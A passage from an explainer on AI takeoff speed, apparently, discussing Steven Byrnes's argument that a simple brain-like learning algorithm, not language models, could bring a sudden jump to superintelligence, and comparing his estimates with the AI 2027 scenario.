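| Governments or companies slow it down | Competition between countries | None |

Of the frictions that could slow takeoff, testing is the one mathematics is most likely to mislead us about. Lean can check a proof that no human could have found, so mathematicians can use results from a system much better than they are. Nobody has an equivalent way to check a business strategy, or the claim that a new AI model is safe.

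### Would hard superintelligence need a different kind of AI?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a sudden takeoff but doesn't think language models will cause it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't discovered yet. He points out that the cortex, the human brain's outer layer, looks much the same throughout, and that the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. People used this same brain to invent farming, science and rockets, although it hadn't evolved for any of them.

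On this view, language models make up for lacking that core with vast amounts of computing and engineering. A system with that core could learn a new job by itself, as a person does, without a research project to adapt it. Byrnes guesses that training such a system to human level might take only a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first unimpressive version to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, takeoff could be very fast even if AI did no AI research, and neither olympiad scores nor Anthropic's figures would give much warning.

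These numbers are guesses. The argument from the brain shows that a general learner is possible without a data centre, but not that people will find one soon, or that the first working version will need only a few more years of work to become superintelligent. Byrnes thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

One objection is that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes replied that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis either, and that its proof might still turn out to be simple. Even the shorter version of the proof found since then is 76,000 lines long. A simpler proof may still be found, and the length of one proof is very weak evidence about how intelligence works.

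The mathematical results are a bigger problem for another of Byrnes's expectations, that language models would help find the new method only in the way that search engines and other research tools do. A model that can find the central algorithm for 3-SAT by itself might also discover a new way to build AI, and the research loop could then lead directly to the sudden takeoff that Byrnes fears. Byrnes replies that it hardly matters who makes the discovery, because the greater danger comes afterwards.

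Byrnes predicts that language models, however much developers extend them, will never start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. A language model that did this would refute the prediction and demonstrate a kind of judgement that a win in mathematics can't, because it would have to make decisions over years without an automatic check on whether they were right.
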